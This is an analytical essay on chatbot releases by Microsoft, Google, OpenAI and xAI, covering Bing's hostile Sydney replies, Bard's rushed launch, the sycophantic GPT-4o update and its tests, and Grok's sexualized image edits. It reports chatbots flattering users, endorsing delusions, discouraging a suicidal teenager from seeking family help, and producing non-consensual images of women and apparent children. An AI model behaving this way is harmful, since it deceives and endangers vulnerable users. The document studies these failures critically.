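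But long conversations were not very rare. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reported that about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. If internal testers had behaved like the public, 500 conversations would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one that long (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Most long conversations were probably harmless, so a test of a few hundred conversations might not have exposed the fault. Still, a company could find it by asking some testers to have long conversations, without inviting people in 169 countries to use the system.

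Microsoft had also received a warning on November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, when a user in India named Deepa Gupta used the company's support forum to post hostile replies from its Sydney chatbot. Fortune (2023) reported that one reply read "you are irrelevant and doomed". Willison found that the posts showed the same kinds of misbehavior that testers encountered in February 2023.

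Nobody with the authority to fix the chatbot seems to have acted on the post. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a customer service representative who was unsure whether the complaint was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, at first said a year of testing had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged his team had missed some cases.

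Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety policy at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board evaluated it (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to get used to following its safety process (*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). It is unclear whether Gupta was using that version, since Microsoft said that Sydney used earlier models.

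The February preview limited the damage. Most Bing users never saw the chatbot at its worst, and Microsoft responded ten days after the launch. The test in India was less successful. It exposed the fault to a small group, as an early stage should, but Microsoft then released the chatbot to a much larger group without fixing the fault.

Outsiders also could not tell whether the chatbot was ready for more users. When Microsoft raised the limits in March, vice president Yusuf Mehdi cited "steady progress with quality of experience" but gave no figures (Neowin, *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10*, 2023).

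### Google's caution and the hurried announcement of Bard

Google had more to lose than OpenAI from a chatbot that made things up, because people relied on Google Search for facts. In January 2020 it described a chatbot called Meena but offered no public demo, citing concerns about safety and bias. It announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, two engineers who had worked on it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, pushed for a public release and left to found Character.AI after executives refused.

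In August 2022, Google began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. The app offered a few narrow activities, including a conversation meant to stay about dogs. This gave Google some feedback but little idea of what people would do with a chatbot that could discuss anything.

ChatGPT changed Google's priorities within weeks. CNBC reported that employees at a December staff meeting asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that Google faced more reputational risk than a small startup and had to move more conservatively. Later that month, the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January, the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. It also described a fast track for reviewing whether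 new products were fair and ethical.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, the day before Microsoft's event. Bard used a smaller version of LaMDA, and at first only selected testers could try it. An advertisement showed Bard claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. After Reuters pointed out the error, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in stock market value in a day.

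The mistake was harmless to users, but a quick search could have caught it, which suggests haste. In April, Bloomberg published more serious complaints from Google employees who had tested Bard before its release. One called it a "pathological liar", and another said its advice on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team reviewing the ethics of Google's AI, had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard unready. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited launch.

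Google remained somewhat cautious. It described Bard as an experiment, opened it through a waiting list in the United States and Britain on March 21, and dropped the list in May. Even so, this is the clearest case of one company's launch changing another's release decision. Google had the technology but had repeatedly declined to offer it to the public. It changed course after a rival's product became popular, without announcing any discovery that made chatbots much safer.

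Microsoft welcomed the effect. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge in February that Google would want to show it could dance, and that he wanted "people to know that we made them dance."

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI defended its releases as part of iterative deployment. In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems gives people and governments time to understand them, adapt the economy and write rules. It also lets developers learn from mistakes while the systems are still fairly weak. If a company instead works in secret for years, he argued, society has to cope with the whole change at once.

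A simple model shows why small steps could help. Suppose that the disruption from a jump in AI capability grows with the square of its size. One jump of size *S* causes *S²* of disruption, while *n* equal steps cause

**n × (S/n)² = S²/n**

Ten steps would then cause a tenth as much disruption as one jump. This depends on disruption growing faster than the size of the jump, and on people having time to adapt between steps. They may not have that time if each release makes the next one come sooner.

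Altman also argued that it might be safer to develop advanced AI early, while computing power was still scarce. If companies waited until they had a lot of unused computing power, a new method could suddenly make AI much more capable. People in the field call this kind of unused potential an overhang. Amodei used the term in 2026 for the period when a few companies knew how powerful chatbots were and the public did not.

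In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single dramatic moment, which had justified extreme caution with GPT-2. It now expected a continuous series of improvements, so it thought the best way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

Bing's release supports the claim that real use reveals faults, because Microsoft learned about long conversations and social uses in a week of public testing. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Mehdi telling Axios that month that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". Amodei, whose company had held back its own chatbot, later said that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people have used it.

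Yet companies do not always learn from a fault once it is found. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Bing's behavior led people at OpenAI to discuss how such models might manipulate users. More than two years later, after a family sued over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The technical causes may have differed from Bing's, but by then the industry had known for years that long conversations needed special testing.

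ChatGPT was a modest technical advance, so in that respect OpenAI followed its policy of small steps, but the number of users still rose in one large jump. To be gradual, a release would have to limit growth in users as well as in capability.

### The case against early releases

The main objection to iterative deployment is that competitors learn from each release too. A company that sees millions of people using a rival's chatbot knows there is a market, and its managers can use this to argue for more money and faster approval. The original developer may have only a few months to apply what it learned before the next, stronger system arrives.

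OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on GPT-4 called this problem "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason the company had spent months testing the model. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how different ways of releasing GPT-4 might affect the risk. They expected that waiting another six months and making a quieter announcement would each reduce it. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, and Microsoft had already put the model into a heavily advertised product.

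Later reports suggest that the pressure continued. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (April 2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff in October 2025. He warned that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

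Withdrawing a chatbot can stop the direct harm it does without stopping the race to release others. Supporters of early release can point out that a company can reverse the release of a system it hosts. Microsoft shortened Bing's conversations almost overnight, and it could have closed the chatbot altogether. But if OpenAI had shut ChatGPT down after a week, Google and other competitors would still have known that the public wanted a chatbot, and they might have hurried to attract ChatGPT's disappointed users.

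This objection weakens once a race is under way. Competitors learn much less about demand from the tenth popular chatbot than from the first, so holding back the tenth protects less. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it released Claude in 2023. But every company can use this argument once one has gone first, and a company that thinks a rival is about to go first can use it even before then.

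### Restraint as a costly signal

Delaying a release might also persuade other companies to be careful. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, examined this possibility in a 2023 paper for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They defined a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will be hurt if it fails to keep its word. A company's claim to care about safety is more believable if the company gives up money for it. They used Anthropic's delay as an example, because the company accepted a possible loss of future revenue, and contrasted it with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's launch seemed to encourage.

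Whether a delay is convincing depends on how much it costs. Let *C* be the profit a company expects to lose by waiting, *R* the value of looking responsible, and *V* the value the company places on avoiding a race. A company that cares only about profit will wait if *R* is greater than *C*. A company that also cares about the race will wait if *R + V* is greater than *C*. Waiting distinguishes between them only when

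**R < C < R + V**

Suppose that looking responsible is worth $20 million to a company. A delay that costs $5 million proves little, because a purely commercial company would accept it too. A $200 million delay is convincing, but a company will choose it only if it values avoiding a race at more than $180 million.

In 2022, hardly anyone knew how popular a chatbot would be, so the expected cost of Anthropic's delay was probably much lower than it looks now that ChatGPT has a billion users. Amodei's later statements about lost business are therefore weaker evidence of the company's motives than they seem. As chief executive, he also has an interest in making those motives look good.

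*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the related problem of how easily a company could fake such a signal. A company that has to delay a launch because its product is unfinished, or because it lacks the computers to serve many users, can describe the delay as restraint. Outsiders would need to know whether the company could have launched the product, and in Anthropic's case they mostly have the company's word.

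The larger problem is that a signal works only if competitors notice it. Anthropic did not publicly explain its delay until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's launch. Before then, OpenAI's staff had only a rumor that Anthropic had a chatbot and would launch it soon, which led OpenAI to hurry ChatGPT's launch. By Anthropic's account, it did have a chatbot but was not about to launch it. Anthropic may therefore have helped start a race while trying to avoid one.

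A company can respond sensibly to a rumor and still make this mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a rival will launch soon, *L* the loss from coming second, and *H* the cost of launching before the product is ready. Launching now makes commercial sense if

**p × L > H**

If launching second would cost a company $100 million and a hasty launch would cost it $20 million, the company should launch whenever it puts the chance of a rival launching first above 20 percent. A rumor that raises its estimate from 10 to 40 percent would change the decision, even if the rival has no plan to launch.

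Anthropic might have lowered OpenAI's estimate by publicly promising not to release first, but the promise would also have revealed that Anthropic had a chatbot worth holding back. OpenAI had drawn attention to GPT-2 in much the same way, and several groups responded by building copies. In April 2026, Anthropic did announce that it was withholding a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published a 244-page report on it (University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*).

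Companies can also withdraw their promises. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) appeared in the same week as news that Anthropic's safety policy no longer included a binding commitment to halt development in certain circumstances. If a company can break a promise with few consequences, competitors have little reason to rely on it. Matsakis cites the ethics consultant Reid Blackman, who argued during the Bing episode that expecting companies to make large financial sacrifices that the law does not require was "a hopeless strategy at scale". Blackman wanted new laws instead, which would bind competitors too.

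### What might have happened without ChatGPT

Measuring the harm ChatGPT caused through competitors would require knowing when they would have released their chatbots without it. Google's decisions changed soon after ChatGPT's launch, and people inside the company linked the two. Microsoft was already testing its chatbot in November 2022, so it might have launched at about the same time anyway, perhaps to fewer people. Anthropic says it was waiting for another company to go first, but nobody knows how long it would have waited.

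Even with those dates, not every harm from Bard or Bing could be attributed to ChatGPT, because some would have happened later anyway. An earlier launch also brought forward the benefits. The extra harm would be whatever came from additional months of use and from weaker preparation, and nobody has measured either. Google's shorter reviews are evidence of weaker preparation, but there is no record of what a slower review would have caught.

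ChatGPT may also have made the arrival of chatbots less abrupt. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, and Microsoft's plans for a search chatbot were well advanced. Without ChatGPT, Bing might have been the first chatbot to become famous worldwide, in February 2023 or somewhat later. People would then have started with a stronger model that sometimes threatened them, without the previous two months to learn that a fluent chatbot can be wrong.

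## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the harm its tests missed

A company that hosts a chatbot can replace the model behind it without launching a new product, so users may not know that anything has changed. OpenAI made GPT-4o available in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year.

Each ChatGPT update went to its existing users, who numbered about 500 million a week by April 2025. The number of users had surprised OpenAI in 2022, but now the company knew how many people would get a new version. It misjudged how the new version would respond to them, and an update on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

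AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is dishonest or bad advice. It can be harmful because a chatbot that agrees with everyone will also agree with a person who is losing touch with reality.

### How OpenAI tested the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose. As with the first ChatGPT, training made highly rated answers more likely. The rating combined several reward signals, which covered things such as accuracy, safety and whether users liked the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

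In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if quality counts for 80 percent of the total, but the flattering one wins by 7.2 to 6.8 if quality counts for only 60 percent. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together had a similar effect, weakening the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

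Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. None of the tests before launch measured sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. An A/B test is a small staged release, staged by number of users rather than by model size. One candidate, which staff called HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

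Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it was controversial when OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, because researchers did not see why it mattered whether people used their demonstrations. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of the company's success.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in its praise of users.

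Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers had found the model's behavior slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Managers had to weigh the judgment of a few experts against good test scores and satisfied users, and they chose to release HH, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

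### The release and the rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late March | Released an earlier update, which staff called GG |
| April 24–25 | Gave HH to all users in stages over two days |
| April 26–27 | Watched early usage and complaints |
| Late on April 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| April 28 | Began restoring GG, which took about 24 hours |
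| May 2 | Published a detailed explanation |

Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. The two-day rollout achieved little as a staged release because it ended before OpenAI had time to learn from it.

The rollback was fast, but it could only make ChatGPT as safe as the version it restored. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described that version, GG, as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

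### Why the A/B test missed the problem

An A/B test can only detect problems that affect what it measures. Most faults, such as slow or wrong answers, lead users to click thumbs-down or stop coming back, but flattery has the opposite effect. Someone who mistakenly believes they have discovered a new law of physics may be delighted when ChatGPT agrees, and may talk to it for hours every day. OpenAI's figures would have shown that person as a very satisfied user.

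The figures were also averages. If 10,000 people had tried HH and seven had come to harm, those seven people's votes would have changed the approval rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even if all seven had disliked it.

OpenAI's monitoring of real conversations could have caught what the test missed, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the investigations team searched only for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. It did not yet search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The first signs reached the company by email in March, when people wrote to Altman and other executives about extraordinary conversations in which, they said, ChatGPT had understood them as nobody else ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but a month later OpenAI still had no test for sycophancy that could stop a launch.

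### Crises and lawsuits

By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. ChatGPT had assured an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation and encouraged a mother in Maine to believe she could talk to spirits. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him information about a method.

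HH cannot explain most of these cases. It was available for less than a week, and Raine's conversations about suicide began a month before its release. If the chatbot was to blame, most of the blame would fall on other versions of GPT-4o, including the one OpenAI restored. The update matters mainly because it showed that OpenAI's tests could not detect this kind of fault.

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself in August. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother.

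In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Soelberg's estate has a separate case in federal court. In April 2026, a judge ruled that the family's suit in California's courts was not enough reason to dismiss the federal case. The ruling was procedural and did not address what ChatGPT did.

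State governments have sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on October 14. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out important circumstances. The request is reasonable, since a complaint includes only what one side selected from what may be thousands of messages. As of December 2026, the families were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026).

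### Prevalence and causation

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15 percent, including some of the same people, seemed unusually attached to the chatbot.

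With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent is 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. These numbers are estimates of how many users were in distress, not of how many were in distress because of ChatGPT. Some people in any large population have psychosis or think about suicide. The harm that the chatbot caused would be

**users × (rate of crises with the chatbot − rate without it)**

and OpenAI estimated only something close to the first rate. If ChatGPT brought on or worsened 1 percent of the 560,000 possible cases, it harmed 5,600 people. If it calmed more people than it upset, the difference could even be negative. OpenAI also made the estimate after it had replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, so the spring's rate may have been different. And as with the detectors for GPT-2's text, most of the flags for something so rare may be false.

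OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran two connected studies on whether using ChatGPT is linked to well-being. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) collected 4,076 survey responses in November 2024 and used software to classify more than 3 million conversations. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with people who used it very heavily. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most conversations had little emotional content. But among the tenth of these users whose conversations were most emotional, such content appeared regularly, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

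For the other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more, even after adjusting for how they had scored on these measures at the start.

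This does not prove that heavy use made them lonely. The researchers randomly assigned each person a kind of conversation, but people chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone having a bad month might have turned to ChatGPT more often. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialized less, but every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season.

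Participants in the experiment also used ChatGPT too little to reproduce the worst cases. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65, while some of the people in crisis had talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. If each participant had a 0.07 percent chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania, there was only about a 50 percent chance that any of the 981 would.

The individual cases are better evidence of how ChatGPT might cause harm, because the messages show it endorsing delusions or discouraging a teenager from seeking help. But the cases don't show how many people would have been well without it. Together with the link between heavy use and dependence, the cases make it likely that GPT-4o harmed some vulnerable people, but there is no sound estimate of how many.

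### How many users a test needs

The formula for finding a rare fault in ChatGPT's conversations works for users too. If a sign of harm appears independently in a share *p* of them, the number needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case is

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p**

For a sign that appears in 0.07 percent of users, that is about 4,300 people.

One case is rarely enough to show that an update caused harm, because users of the old version have crises too. In an A/B test with 4,300 people in each group, a new version that doubled the rate of crises would produce about six cases, compared with about three in the old version's group, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The last column below shows how many people each group needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5 percent significance level.

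| How often the sign appears | Users needed to see one case | Users needed per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 percent | 4,300 | 34,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.4 million |

OpenAI had enough users to run tests of any of these sizes. But the calculation assumes that every case appears during the test and that somebody recognizes it. If only a share *f* of cases develops before the test ends, and reviewers recognize a share *d* of those, the chance of catching at least one is

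**1 − (1 − p × f × d)ⁿ**

If one case in ten develops during the test and reviewers recognize half of those, finding a sign with a frequency of 0.07 percent takes about 86,000 users instead of 4,300. If nobody is looking, *d* is zero, and the test will miss the sign however many users it includes. The same is true if the harm takes six weeks to develop and the test lasts two. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users whose crises lasted for weeks or months, so a short test would have missed much of the damage even with good monitoring.

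Selecting heavy users for a test can help more than testing more users. If all the cases are among the heaviest tenth of users, the rate in that group is 0.7 percent, and a test needs about 430 of these users to have a 95 percent chance of including a case. The research with MIT had suggested that heavy users were the group to watch, and OpenAI had these results before it released HH.

### Harm that OpenAI had foreseen

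OpenAI's staff had discussed the danger to vulnerable users since 2020. Replika, an app for creating AI companions, was one of the first customers for OpenAI's API. Some users fell in love with their companions or relied on them to cope with depression. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues thought adults should be free to use an app like Replika. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

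Sycophancy was also a known risk. A researcher had described it in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it admitted that this work had not yet become part of its launch process.

In OpenAI's defense, knowing that a problem can happen doesn't tell a company how often it will. The company said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and it had not expected several individually useful changes to combine so badly. These are good reasons for failing to predict the size of the problem but weaker ones for not measuring it, since OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy without predicting how people would use the chatbot.

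### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider stopping a launch over problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early testing phase for volunteers. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, because there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

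In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas more often. The company also added reminders to take breaks, parental controls, and searches for conversations about suicide and self-harm. In October, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

OpenAI reported that, in an automated test on difficult mental health conversations, an October update to GPT-5 behaved as intended 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. Clinicians found 39 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. This is a more modest improvement than the automated scores suggest, though the two tests used different comparisons. Such answers are also hard to judge, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the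 time.

Psychiatrists at Stanford University who tested GPT-5 with the nonprofit Common Sense Media in October found it better than GPT-4o at noticing mental health problems, but it still could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over many messages. OpenAI later began simulating extended conversations in its tests. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In the company's tests, the notes improved safe responses by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm that developed over several conversations. These tests directly address slow harm, though a simulated user cannot become dependent on a chatbot the way a person can.

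OpenAI still faced pressure to keep users. Some people found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. The company also let users choose ChatGPT's personality. Hosted access allowed OpenAI to replace GPT-4o on its servers, but the more attached people had become to the model, the harder it was to withdraw.

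### Whether finding the harm required a wide release

Supporters of iterative deployment can cite the HH update as evidence for their policy. The update had passed OpenAI's tests and a small group of users had approved it, but the public found the fault within two days. OpenAI concluded that tests will not catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle changes in tone.

The argument has some force, but OpenAI's own staff had noticed the flattery before the release. The public's reaction made the company more certain of the problem and put pressure on it to act. Users quickly noticed the silly praise for bad ideas, but the more serious harm was harder to see, and it continued under GG for months while hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. Much of what is publicly known about that harm comes from journalists and grieving families, not from OpenAI's monitoring. A wide release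 may be enough to produce rare harm, but a company still has to look for that harm to find it.

Finding the harm also didn't require 500 million people, more than 100,000 times the 4,300 in the simplest calculation. OpenAI could have limited HH to perhaps 100,000 users for two months, included many heavy users, and had software and clinicians look for signs of distress. Everyone else would have waited two months for any improvements in the update. Some harm might still have been too rare or too slow to find, and people in the test could have been hurt, but far fewer than in a full release.

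Such a test also raises an ethical problem. Phang and colleagues argue that people should be told about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose whether to join. But volunteers may be healthier or more skeptical than the people most at risk, and someone in the middle of a delusion may be unable to give meaningful consent.

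## Grok's image tools before and after the paywall of January 2026

OpenAI dealt with its flattering update by changing ChatGPT for everyone, but a company can also leave a model as it is and change who may use it. On January 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI began letting only paying subscribers request images from the public account of its chatbot, Grok. Users of xAI's social network X had by then spent more than a week getting Grok to turn ordinary photos into sexualized pictures of women and apparent children.

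### From free editing to technical blocks

Since early 2025, X users had been able to mention Grok in a post and get a public answer. In December 2025, xAI let them make and edit images this way too. The tools were free at first, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to change the person's clothes.

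xAI seems to have prepared little for misuse. CNN reported that Musk had complained in a meeting about the limits on Grok's image tool, and that three key members of the safety team left in the weeks before the trend took off. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that the team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million users a month.

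On December 28, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualized images of two young girls. Three days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes another post from the account, which admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its company is doing, and the image tool stayed free for almost another week.

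The paywall covered only one way of using the tool. People without a subscription who mentioned Grok in a post now got an invitation to subscribe, at $8 a month according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*. But CNN found that anyone could still use an "edit image" button on pictures uploaded to X, and that Grok's separate website and app still made images for free. The research group CIR found that the website did not require a login. In CIR's *Grok'd*, a staff member describes getting it to edit a childhood photo of themselves to show them in a bikini, without having to show any identification.

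On January 14, X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that these measures applied to subscribers too. X also blocked users from generating such images of real people in places where the law forbids them. Afterward, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules did not cover the app or the website.

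### What outsiders counted

The largest count comes from the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. The reporters used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 of these images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

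The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from December 29 to January 8. About 65 percent were sexualized, which implies a total of some 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000. Because that estimate is based on so few cases, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

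CCDH counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualized. It did not look at the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news points out in *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images will therefore have been jokes or pictures that people made of themselves. But a very large number were probably non-consensual, because in another sample, 95 percent of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to somebody else.

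That sample came from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, which collected 20,000 of Grok's images between December 25 and January 1 without filtering for any kind of content. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53 percent of the images showed people in minimal clothing. When the group repeated the measurement on January 13 and 14, the share was below 10 percent. Of these counts, only this one uses the same measure before and after the paywall.

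The most careful study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), covers a later period, when both the paywall and the technical measures were in force. It sampled Grok's public conversations at random times from February 19 to March 27. Of about 50,000 conversations in which Grok had produced an image, an AI model flagged 2,643. A human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of these, or about 3 percent of the 50,000, a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and received it.

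| Period | Who could get images from Grok's account | What the count found |
|---|---|---|
| December 22–30 | Anyone | 311,762 images (Conger and colleagues) |
| December 25–January 1 | Anyone | 53 percent showed minimal clothing (AI Forensics) |
| December 31–January 8 | Anyone | More than 4.4 million images (Conger and colleagues) |
| January 13–14 | Subscribers | Under 10 percent showed minimal clothing (AI Forensics) |
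| February 19–March 27 | Subscribers, with technical blocks | 3 percent of image conversations confirmed as abuse (Fontana and colleagues) |

The table's figures of 53 percent and 3 percent measure different things, so they do not show a fall. AI Forensics counted any picture of a person in minimal clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those where someone had explicitly asked to sexualize a real person. Fontana and colleagues had no sample from before the paywall, so they could not say whether the rate had risen or fallen.

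### How much of the fall came from the paywall

Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22 percent of the images in AI Forensics' data before January 9 and nearly all of them afterward. If they kept making images at the same rate and nobody new subscribed, the paywall cut the number of images by 78 percent. Conger and colleagues also report a significant drop after the paywall.

The fall in the share of images showing minimal clothing is harder to explain. A paywall reduces the number of people asking, but subscribers have no obvious reason to ask for much tamer pictures than everyone else. AI Forensics thinks X had added some safeguards, apparently before it announced them. Users may also have been tiring of the joke after two weeks.

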